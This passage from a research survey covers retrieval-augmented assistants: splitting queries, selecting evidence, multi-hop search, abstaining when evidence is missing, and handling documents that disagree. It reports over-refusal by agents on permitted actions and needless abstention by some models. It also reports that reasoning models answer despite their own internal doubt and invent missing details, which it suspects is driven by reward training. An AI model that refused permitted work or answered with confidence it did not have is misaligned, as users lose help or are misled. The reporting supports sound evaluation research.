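Ju and colleagues' solution is to train the retriever for coverage. They took about 90,000 search queries with sub-questions and had a language model rate how well each candidate document answered each sub-question. They then trained the retriever to rank documents that answer at least half of the sub-questions above documents that answer none. It found 67%, 63% and 59% of the nuggets, a clear improvement for its size, but a general embedding model more than 50 times larger found 70%, 66% and 61% without this training.

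Splitting a query into its separate conditions can make the search worse when a single document must meet all of them. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a light gaming laptop with 16GB of RAM, at least 512GB of storage and a price below $1,500. A search for any one of these conditions matches far too many laptops. On queries with four or more conditions, splitting lowered the quality of the first search by 1.6 to 4.3 points on a 100-point ranking score. It improved reranking by 3.9 to 7.6 points, because the reranker could check a short list of candidates against a few conditions at a time. Yin and colleagues therefore search with the whole query and split it only for the reranker.

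The splits kept two or three conditions together. Searching for every condition separately lowered the average score in a preliminary test from 72.7 to 58.7. So a developer who turns on decomposition for every long question would help some users and harm others.

### Choosing passages that complement one another

After splitting a question, a system must still choose which passages to keep. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, treat this as a covering problem. Their system writes ten sub-questions, fetches 100 documents by keyword search and ranks them with a retriever trained for coverage. A second model estimates whether each document answers each sub-question. The system then repeatedly picks the document that answers the most sub-questions not yet covered, until it has ten documents. The retriever's ranking breaks ties and fills the remaining places when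 no document answers another sub-question.

In the handbook example, suppose three passages state only the number of weeks, and a fourth also states that part-time staff get the same. A ranking by relevance might put the first three at the top. Tu and colleagues' method would pick the fourth passage first because it answers two sub-questions. If the estimates are correct, picking passages this way is guaranteed to cover at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) as many sub-questions as the best possible selection.

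The rule can hide disagreements between sources, and coverage scores don't capture this. The 2024 and 2026 leave paragraphs answer the same sub-question, so once the system has picked one, it treats the other as redundant. If there is room for only a few passages, the generator may never receive the evidence that the handbooks disagree.

On 56 TREC questions, the complete method raised α-nDCG for the first ten documents from 0.625 to 0.702. Perfect sub-questions would have raised it only to 0.718, but perfect knowledge of which document contains which nugget would have raised it to 0.887, so the hard part is judging what a document covers.

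The improvement is smaller than it looks, because subtopic recall rose only from 74% to 77%. Most of the gain therefore came from ranking the documents in a better order, which probably matters less to a generator that receives all ten anyway. Tu and colleagues ran no significance tests on these retrieval results, and they chose one of the settings on the same questions they used for testing.

They also found that better coverage did not lead to fuller answers. On the 54 questions they could score, their selection of documents contained 80% of the nuggets, and a selection based on the answer key contained 89%. The answers written from these selections contained 27% and 25%. Most of the loss happened after retrieval, since only about a third of the nuggets the generator received appeared in the answer. Across two collections, their method's answers were no fuller than those from a plain relevance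 ranking.

It helped to have the model read its first answer, name the documents it had underused, and write a new answer from the same ten documents, whereas asking for 18 sentences instead of 12 did not help. After two rounds of this rewriting, answers fully stated 42% of the most important facts, up from 34%, and a third round brought no further gain. The share of sentences supported by their cited documents fell from 70% to 66%, which could be chance. When Tu and colleagues instead gave the model the text of the missing facts, it repeated most of them, but only 41% of its sentences were then supported by the cited documents.

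The generator had 7 billion parameters, and larger models may omit less. But the two models in Mohammadi's pilot were also small, and they omitted much less, at most 7% of the covered parts. The likely reason is that generators rarely skip a part that the user asks for explicitly but leave out many facts that a broad question only implies.

### Chains of lookups

When a question is a chain, with each part depending on an earlier answer, the assistant can't write all the searches in advance. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) has a language model write one self-contained sub-question at a time, based on the original question and the answers so far, until a smaller model judges that the answers are enough. The quality of the sub-questions matters too. In *SEARCH-R* (2026), using a model trained to split questions, rather than models without that training, increased the overlap between answers and reference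 answers by 23.9%. Even so, only 34% of the full system's answers matched the reference exactly.

The most detailed test of this approach is *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, January 2026), which gave eleven models 1,186 chemistry questions that needed one to four hops. Each model answered the questions without documents, with exactly the paragraphs each question was built from ("ideal evidence"), and with iterative retrieval.

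In iterative retrieval, the first search used the original question and returned ten passages. The model then wrote a partial answer and either finished or wrote a new query for the next hop, with a limit of five searches. At each step it received the ten newest passages, up to two passages from each earlier step, and its previous queries and partial answers.

Average accuracy was 37.2% without documents, 69.1% with ideal evidence and 80.9% with iterative retrieval. All eleven models did better with iterative retrieval than with ideal evidence, by between 2.7 percentage points (Mistral Large) and 25.6 (GPT-4o). This is surprising because ideal evidence contains everything needed and almost nothing else, and is only about 750 tokens long even for four-hop questions.

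But iterative retrieval also gives a model more opportunity to reason. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens per question when given ideal evidence and 449 when using iterative retrieval. Astaraki and colleagues therefore retested three models with ideal evidence and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence, step-by-step reasoning | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
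| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

About four fifths of the staged search's advantage disappears once the models reason over the ideal evidence. The staged search itself may account for the remaining 3 to 4 points. Astaraki and colleagues emphasise that it still came out ahead, and that the standard Claude model wrote fewer tokens with it than when reasoning over ideal evidence. For a developer, though, letting the model reason before it answers has the larger effect.

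Iteration also introduced errors. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only with iterative retrieval, but it missed about 11% that it had answered correctly when given ideal evidence. On average, 6.7% of the answers that models got right from memory became wrong once the models searched.

Astaraki and colleagues examined the remaining errors on questions that each model could not answer from memory. Accuracy was 49.2% when the search missed the evidence for at least one reasoning step, compared with 77.9% when it found evidence for every step. Runs that stopped before they had enough evidence were 61.5% accurate, compared with 74.2% for runs that stopped at the right time. Searching for too long mainly used more resources.

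The worst results came when the search focused on a similar but wrong chemical family, for instance benzylic compounds when the question required phenoxyl ones. Accuracy was 30.9% in these runs and 84.8% in the others. The error occurred on 11% of questions with GPT-5 and 24% with Mistral Large. It may not have caused the whole difference in accuracy, because hard questions are more likely to lead to both a bad search and a wrong answer.

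In 87.3% of the wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the correct answer, but the model chose another entity, merged several or answered vaguely. The figure was still 58.6% when Astaraki and colleagues counted only runs that had found the evidence for every hop. Better retrieval alone would therefore leave many of these errors in place. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may make fewer such errors.

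Some models also skipped searches they needed. GPT-5 stopped after the mandatory first search, before it had evidence for every hop, on 32% of the multi-hop questions that it could answer from memory. These answers may well have been correct, but the retrieved documents did not fully support them.

### How often users ask such questions

None of these tests can measure how common multi-part questions are. Mohammadi wrote his own questions, and the chemistry questions were built from paragraphs that someone had already linked. Ju and colleagues trained on search queries from real Bing users, but the set contains only queries that call for several searches, and they don't report what share of all queries these make up.

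The share of users' questions that have several parts determines how much the problem matters. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of single questions and 30% of multi-part questions wrong. If 5% of its users' questions have several parts, its total error rate is 11%, and multi-part questions account for about one error in seven. If 40% do, the total is 18%, and they account for two thirds of the errors. A developer can only find out the share by sampling the assistant's logs, where the parts of a question are often less clearly separated than in a test.

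## Controlled tests with missing evidence

The handbooks don't name an approver for parental leave, so the assistant should report that this information is missing. Researchers test whether models do this by giving them questions along with documents that don't contain enough information to answer those questions, then counting how often the models answer anyway.

### How evidence can be missing

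In the simplest case, the collection has nothing on the subject, such as when an employee asks about a gym subsidy that no document mentions. A near miss is harder because the collection has a relevant passage that doesn't answer the question. For example, an employee might ask who approves parental leave when the handbook states only that line managers approve annual leave. A careless reader would take that passage as the answer.

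A question can also have a false premise, such as "Why did the company cut parental leave in 2026?" when the company raised it. The assistant can use the documents to correct the employee, so "I don't know" would be a poor reply. Other questions are ambiguous. For example, "How many weeks of leave do I get?" could refer to parental, annual or sick leave. The assistant can ask which one the employee means, or answer for all three.

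Sometimes the evidence exists but the person asking isn't allowed to see it. Tallam (2026) points out in *Partial Evidence Bench* that a system can enforce these access rules correctly and still produce an answer that looks complete.

Near misses are difficult partly because a model's confidence can depend more on how much evidence it has than on what that evidence contains. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) used questions that need three paragraphs and showed a model two of them at a time. The model usually succeeded only when the pair included the paragraph with the last step, but its confidence was similar for every pair. The paper's calibration method kept confidence low until that paragraph appeared. Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026), cited in *PRIME* (2026), also concerns how well a model's choice to answer or abstain matches the evidence.

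### Sufficient context

To count these errors, researchers need a rule for when the documents are enough to answer a question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Sufficient Context* that many later studies cite. Under this rule, a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the text the model receives. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

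A system can apply this definition before it writes an answer, whereas Rashkin and colleagues' test needs a statement to check against a source. Neither requires the source to be accurate, so under this definition the outdated 2024 handbook alone is sufficient context for the question about weeks of leave.

Joren and colleagues count contradictory or inconclusive text as insufficient unless it also contains a way to resolve the doubt. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would show that he lives in France. For an ambiguous question, the context has to distinguish the possible readings and answer the question under each one. If an employee asks about leave without saying which kind, a handbook that lists parental, annual and sick leave separately would be sufficient.

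Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, many of them near misses. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 107 of these labels (93%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 96%. Without the example, it matched 87%. FLAMe, a smaller model, matched 88%. It processes the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole context if any one piece is sufficient, so it could reject a context whose evidence is spread over two pieces.

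### Models often answer anyway

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is intended, since the documents did answer many of the questions. But all the models gave wrong answers in many cases where the context was insufficient.

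The models also gave correct but ungrounded answers in 35% to 62% of cases with missing evidence. Often they had learned the answer in training. In other cases they had a good chance of guessing correctly, as with yes/no questions, or could supply one missing link in a chain of reasoning.

The problem persists in newer tests. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) instructed 12 generators to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, but the generators still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no entry in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

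How researchers remove the evidence affects the result. If they delete the relevant passage or pair a question with unrelated documents, a model may detect that evidence is missing from superficial signs, such as how few words the question and the text share. Chen and colleagues therefore also swapped facts and questions while keeping features such as word use similar. *SURE-RAG* (2026) found similar shortcuts when it reused a fact-checking dataset. For *GaRAGe*, Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues instead had people annotate over 35,000 passages that real searches had returned for 2,366 questions.

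Chen and colleagues also showed that a separate check, taking about 37 milliseconds per question, can judge whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient before the generator runs. No single signal worked on every dataset, so a developer would have to test such a check on their own documents.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the supportive version, all five passages came from sources that answer the question. In the degraded version, two of the five were distractors, passages that ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. In the missing version, all five were distractors. For the misleading version, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one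 and added four distractors.

When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. When given a misleading passage, they answered between 14% and 74%, depending on the model and the question set. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

Setiawan compared five ways of deciding when to abstain. In two of them, the model also answers from memory. One abstains if this answer differs from the one based on the passages. The other uses a second model to check each passage against the answer from memory, and abstains if any passage contradicts it. If the model has no confident answer from memory, both methods keep the decision it made using the passages.

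| Method | Answers with a misleading passage | Answers with supportive passages | Abstains with degraded passages on questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparison of the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Comparison of passages with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

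Answering did not violate the instruction to abstain if information was lacking, because the altered passage supplies a complete answer. The context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. The other four passages don't contain the answer, so the models could usually detect the error only from parametric knowledge, and they answered just 12% of these questions correctly from memory. Setiawan concludes that such an instruction checks whether evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

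The models abstained on 82% of multi-hop questions, compared with 52% of mostly single-hop ones. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the chain between facts, which makes the passage look odd. The results may not carry over to large models, which the study did not test.

Setiawan's 3% for missing evidence seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' 40% or more, but the difference probably comes from test design. Setiawan's models filled in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain", so they always had an explicit option to abstain. Even without guidance, they answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence in five of the six combinations of model and question set. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) similarly found that an explicit option to abstain made medical models more cautious, while larger models and advanced prompting brought little improvement. Another difference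 is that Chen and colleagues removed many of the superficial signs that make a gap easy to notice. Adding an abstention field to the output takes developers little work and is worth trying, but a low error rate on obvious gaps is weak evidence of how a model will handle near misses.

### Reasoning models and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning made models worse at noticing that evidence is missing. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, without a retriever. The questions that call for abstention fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, facts that may have changed since training, subjective questions, contexts that lack a detail, and questions with unclear intent.

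Recall here is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Questions with false premises or missing details remained difficult even for the model that did best on average.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which made up much of their training. When one of them had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed the same or fell. It sometimes invented the missing detail while reasoning. In other cases, a model expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the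 Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models register internally whether a problem is solvable but don't act on it.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training rewards are responsible. A model that earns points only for correct final answers can gain them by guessing but never by abstaining. In one series of models with published training stages, abstention got worse after the stage that used such rewards. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

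The study is weaker evidence about current assistants than its size suggests, because the tested models are old and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on only 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The judge also counted a caveat or a partial answer as abstention. Developers can run a later version of the test, UK Government BEIS's *AbstentionBench*, on newer models, but it uses the same small judge by default.

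Some newer agents abstain too much. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) uses pairs of tasks in which a missing fact permits an action in one version and forbids it in the other. When the action was permitted, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash abstained or escalated in 55.3% of cases if it could not look up the fact, and in 30.8% if it could. The 30.8% rate shows over-refusal, but the 55.3% rate is hard to call an error because the agent had no way to know that the action was allowed.

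The wording of a conversation also affects whether a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier answer from the assistant lowered abstention by 32 percentage points for one model when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised abstention by 41 points for another model. This user asked the model to confirm the claim, and the test counted "I can't confirm that" as abstaining, so the user's insistence may not explain the whole increase. A test with isolated questions can miss how an assistant behaves later in a conversation.

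### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues decided against refusing whenever the context is insufficient, because that would discard the many correct answers models give in such cases. Their alternative, selective generation, combines FLAMe's sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. They obtained this estimate either by asking the model for a probability or by having it generate 20 answers and repeatedly judge whether they were right.

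A logistic regression learns from past answers how to weigh the model's confidence and the sufficiency label, and combines them into one score. The assistant answers if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy among answered questions by over 10 percentage points in the best case, for Gemma 27B at low coverage (the share of questions the assistant answers). For the same model on a harder dataset, adding the sufficiency label gave no improvement.

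Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions. The documents answer 800 of them, and any answer to the other 200 counts as wrong. These invented figures show what different thresholds might do:

| Rule | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share of given answers that are wrong | Answers when it should abstain | Abstains when the evidence is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 740 | 260 | 26% | 100% | 0% |
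| Answer if the score is at least 0.5 | 700 | 90 | 11% | 30% | 9% |
| Answer if the score is at least 0.8 | 500 | 20 | 4% | 5% | 36% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If abstentions and wrong answers each carry a penalty of one unit, answering everything gives the lowest total penalty. The penalty for abstaining reflects the employee having to ask someone else. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to three units, a threshold of 0.5 is best, with a total of 480 compared with 540 for 0.8. At ten units, 0.8 is best, with a total of 680 compared with 1,110 for 0.5.

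More generally, if a wrong answer carries *c* times the penalty of abstaining and a correct one carries none, the assistant should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − 1/*c*. That is 67% for *c* = 3 and 90% for *c* = 10. The rule only works if the scores match real probabilities. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* that training a model to refuse better doesn't necessarily improve this match.

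Developers need to report both how often the assistant answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains when it should answer. An assistant that refuses every question has a perfect score on the first measure but is useless. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes systems that can abstain by their coverage, which is the share of cases they accept, and their error rate on those cases. These figures are useful, but they change with the mix of questions. If more questions lack evidence, coverage falls even when the assistant behaves as before.

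*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) shows that a high rate of correct abstention doesn't rule out unnecessary abstention. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on every task with contradictory evidence, but the Claude models also had the strongest tendency to abstain when they had enough information.

Some abstentions on answerable questions replace wrong answers. In Setiawan's test, the instruction to abstain turned 378 answers into abstentions even though the passages supported an answer, and 54% of those 378 answers had been wrong. For that study, the table's last column therefore counts only questions that the model had shown it could answer correctly.

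An assistant also has options besides answering and refusing. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* suggests retrieving more text or reranking the retrieved results, which can help if the evidence is in the collection.

### Strict refusal in law and medicine

The case for strict refusal is that a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, by Huang, Datla and colleagues, assumes this is true in finance and healthcare but does not show it. The assumption is plausible for a drug dose or a filing deadline. A correct guess is also less useful in these fields if the reader can't verify it.

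Tests suggest that models won't reliably abstain by themselves. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and added "I abstain" as a choice. Even leading models rarely chose it. This is strong evidence of overconfidence, but an exam format may push a model to answer more than a doctor's open question would.

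In law, the missing evidence is often a fact that the user left out of the question. *InsufficiencyBench* turns 58 legal questions into 144 variants that lack a fact on which the outcome depends. A model has to detect that a fact is missing, identify it and withhold its conclusion. For example, if a tenant leaves out the date of a notice, the assistant may be unable to tell whether there is still time to challenge it. It can still explain the rule and ask for the date, which a blanket refusal would prevent.

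*PRIME* offers evidence for such a middle course. Its agent checked US clinical-trial registrations against reporting rules and could conclude that a trial must report results, that the results are due, or that they are late, but only when its recorded checks supported the conclusion under the rules it had. In a test with 600 registrations, one version often stopped at a weaker conclusion and gave an unsupported one for 0.3% of registrations. Another version ran further checks to reach the strongest conclusion available. It scored higher for usefulness (47.7 versus 32.3) but gave an unsupported conclusion for 3.2% of registrations. Both versions gave some conclusion for 92.5% of registrations. In a larger run, most of the unsupported conclusions involved deadline extensions that the programmed rules omitted, so even a strict evidence requirement depends on correct rules.

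Developers can also train models to ask for missing information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this. The model got better at abstaining and at requesting clarification, and it still performed well on answerable questions.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared an ordinary clinical prompt with one that makes the model check its evidence. The gain in safety depended on the judge. The loss of helpfulness depended on the model, so it has to be measured for each assistant.

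In both fields, it makes sense to be strict about the diagnosis, dose or legal conclusion and to let the assistant report whatever else the documents support. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram. Without the dog's weight, any specific dose would be a guess, but the assistant can ask for the weight and explain the calculation.

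## Controlled tests with documents that disagree

When retrieved documents disagree, the right reply depends on why they disagree. If an employee asks about parental leave and the figure has changed over the years, the assistant should give only the figure in the current handbook. If colleagues are divided over whether the new open-plan office works well, an employee who asks about it should be told so. Researchers therefore have to decide what kind of conflict they are creating before they can grade an answer.

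### Six reasons for a conflict

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, distinguish six types of conflict and provide a test set, ContextConflict, that covers all of them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The 2024 handbook gives 12 weeks of leave, the 2026 handbook 16 | The figure for the date the question is about |
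| Misinformation | An intranet post gives 20 weeks, which was never the policy | The true figure |
| Inferential | Only permanent staff get leave, interns are not permanent staff, and yet a third page lists leave for interns | The conclusion that the evidence supports, or "uncertain" if it leads to opposite conclusions |
| Ambiguity | Two employees are called Anna Berg and have different jobs | Both people, kept apart |
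| Granularity | One page describes leave as paid, another as paid at 90% of salary | Both statements, and the fact that they are compatible |
| Perspective | Managers like the open-plan office and the staff council wants it gone | Every position, without favouring one |

Yang and colleagues also give rules for borderline cases. A conflict is temporal if every document was true at some point, and misinformation if at least one never was. Statements can both be true if they differ in level of detail, but not if they take opposing positions. In an ambiguity conflict, each document makes sense by itself, while an inferential conflict appears only when the reader combines several documents.

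Researchers can apply these rules because they know which documents are true, but an assistant often lacks this information. If the leave paragraphs have no dates, "12 weeks" could be an old policy or a typing error, and it is unclear whether to look for a date or a more reliable source.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that web searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question itself was unambiguous. The share in a company's own collection could be quite different. Ranking by relevance doesn't filter out such conflicts. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on medical questions and found that contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate.

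### Accuracy by type of conflict

ContextConflict has 5,781 items from ten existing datasets. For about 30% of them, GPT-5 helped to write conflicting statements or add dates, but the correct answers came from the original datasets or from human annotators. Temporal, misinformation and inferential items have one correct answer, so Yang and colleagues graded them by accuracy. These are the results for six of the seven models:

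| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Most temporal items require some calculation. One asks which university a named researcher attended in 2030. The first document places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second is a made-up news item dated December 2038, which says he has just completed 14 years at Macquarie University. Those years include 2030, so the expected answer is Macquarie. The employee's question about leave needs no calculation, but it doesn't mention a date, so the assistant has to assume the employee means today.

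The misinformation scores are harder to interpret. One item includes a true statement that the drug metformin speeds recovery from lung fibrosis in mice and two false statements, in the same scientific style, that suggest the opposite. The model must answer yes or no, and an answer that reported the disagreement would count as wrong. Nothing in the text shows which statements are false, so a model needs parametric knowledge or luck to answer correctly.

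Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest accuracy on misinformation but the highest RAGAS faithfulness. It may have relied more than the other models on the documents, including the false ones. Relying on the documents would usually be desirable in a staff handbook assistant.

Inferential conflicts were the hardest for most of the models. In one item, the question is whether a Czech choral conductor loved music. According to one statement, people who write instructional books on music are often enthusiastic about it, but according to another, scholars may study liturgical chant for historical or religious reasons. The expected answer is "uncertain", so a model that picks the more appealing line of reasoning is wrong even if each step is sound.

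### The first document has the most influence

For ambiguity, granularity and perspective conflicts, a good answer uses all the documents. Yang and colleagues measured how evenly an answer draws on them using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A small language model estimates the answer's log-probability, averaged over its tokens, given each possible subset of the documents. A document's contribution is the average increase in this value when the document is added to a subset.

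Suppose an assistant has profiles of two people called Anna Berg, and its answer is mostly about the first. The answer's log-probability is −3.0 without documents, −1.2 with only the first profile, −2.2 with only the second, and −1.0 with both. The first profile adds 1.8 on its own and 1.2 when the second is already there, so its average contribution is 1.5. The second adds 0.8 and 0.2, so its average contribution is 0.5. Their shares of the total are 75% and 25%.

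The balance score is a Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, rescaled to run from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one document accounts for everything). Any negative contributions count as zero. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the shares of *n* documents from smallest to largest, then

balance = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) × *pᵢ* / (*n* − 1)

For two documents, this is the difference between the shares, which is 0.5 for the two profiles. The best model for each type of conflict scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.34 and 0.42.

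On 108 answers, the measure agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Kappa was about 0.5 in each case, which is only moderate agreement, so people also differ on how much each document contributed to an answer.

An answer can draw evenly on its sources and still be wrong. "Anna Berg is an accountant who also runs the warehouse" could use both profiles equally while merging two people into one. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that equal use is the wrong target when one source is much better than another.

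All seven models relied more on earlier documents. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first document accounted for 69% of the answer in ambiguity conflicts, although these items average about three documents. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents, whichever came first still accounted for 59%. Shuffling keeps this preference from consistently favouring the documents that the search ranks highest, but it can't remove the preference, because some document always has to come first.

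In an assistant, the retriever or reranker usually sets the order of the retrieved passages. The two leave paragraphs score almost the same, so a trivial difference in wording could determine which comes first. If the preference also applies to questions with one correct answer, that difference could also determine whether the employee reads 12 or 16.

The models seem to represent many conflicts internally. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on two models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For most types of conflict, the classifiers were good at telling conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones. But the consistent sets were often made by removing documents, so the classifiers may have relied partly on input length. The classifiers did little better than chance on news articles that differ only in emphasis and choice of facts.

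Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the position bias by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They recorded the activations for each document on its own and averaged them to get a neutral point. When the model received all the documents together, its activations were closer to those for the first document. They calculated the average direction from these combined-document activations to the neutral point and shifted the model's activations in that direction at every token.

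Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7% and lowered its imbalance on ambiguity conflicts from 0.42 to 0.31. But another form of steering, which makes the model rely more on its context in general, also raised temporal accuracy, to 34.7%. Most of the first method's gain in temporal accuracy may therefore have little to do with the order of the documents.

With steering, Llama still got most temporal items wrong, and its answers to items with one correct answer became slightly less faithful to the documents. gpt-oss-20b gained 10 percentage points on inferential conflicts but only 1 on temporal ones. Yang and colleagues didn't test larger models. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so developers can't use it with commercial models they access over the internet.

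### Why faithfulness scores miss contradictions

An answer can leave out one side of a dispute and still contain only supported claims, so a developer who monitored only faithfulness would miss the omission. On perspective conflicts, for example, gpt-oss-20b scored 92.5% on faithfulness but about 0.35 on balance.

Many faithfulness scores also treat the retrieved documents as a single source. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits an answer into small claims and calculates the share that the documents support. A claim counts as supported if one document supports it, no matter how many others contradict it. "Parental leave is 12 weeks" therefore passes even if the retrieved documents include the 2026 handbook, which contradicts it.

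ConflictScore, the measure that Liu and colleagues propose, compares each claim with each document separately. A judge model decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The measure then reports two numbers, both of which should be low: the share of claims that are conflicted, and the average contradiction ratio. For a single claim, this ratio is

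contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

In one ConflictScore example, a model answers that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supports this claim and five contradict it. FActScore would give the answer a perfect score. Under ConflictScore, the answer's only claim is conflicted, so the share of conflicted claims is 1.0, and the contradiction ratio is 5/6, or 0.83. After receiving this feedback, the model rewrote the answer to include both the security advantages described in most of the documents and the risk raised in the remaining one.

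The share of conflicted claims can be misleading without the contradiction ratio. If the assistant invented "14 weeks", both handbooks would contradict the claim and neither would support it. The claim would not count as conflicted, but its ratio would be 1.

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents from existing datasets, to test whether a judge model can detect conflicts. Three judge models each classified about 93% correctly. Of 50 sampled errors by one judge, 28 were mistakes in the dataset's labels. The judges were less reliable on contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. On these questions, they reported a conflict for 14% to 29% of the claims that had none, although there were only 79 such claims.

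Conflict detection can also serve as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues had four models use web search results to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then showed each model the conflicts in its answer and asked it to reconsider. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 1.9 when they only prompted the model to watch for conflicts.

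The safeguard also introduced a few errors. One model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned. After the feedback, it changed its answer to say that chewing gum is illegal, because several documents said so. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it can't correct for a misleading majority. It is also slow, because the judge has to compare every claim with every document.

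### Whether the score can recognise a fair summary

Liu and colleagues also tested whether prompts can make models more balanced. Models wrote 100 short reports from documents that disagree on contested questions. One prompt only asked for a report, a second also asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and pointing out conflicts.

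| Share of conflicted claims | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The prompts barely improved the score, and the detailed rules made it worse for Qwen3-32B, but the score may not register real improvement. Suppose an assistant writes "The 2024 handbook gives 12 weeks of leave and the 2026 handbook gives 16." If the judge treats this sentence as one claim, each handbook supports part of it. Partial support counts as support, so the claim isn't conflicted. If the judge splits the sentence into one claim about 12 weeks and another about 16, one handbook may support each claim while the other contradicts it. The share of conflicted claims could therefore be 0 or 1 for the same fair sentence.

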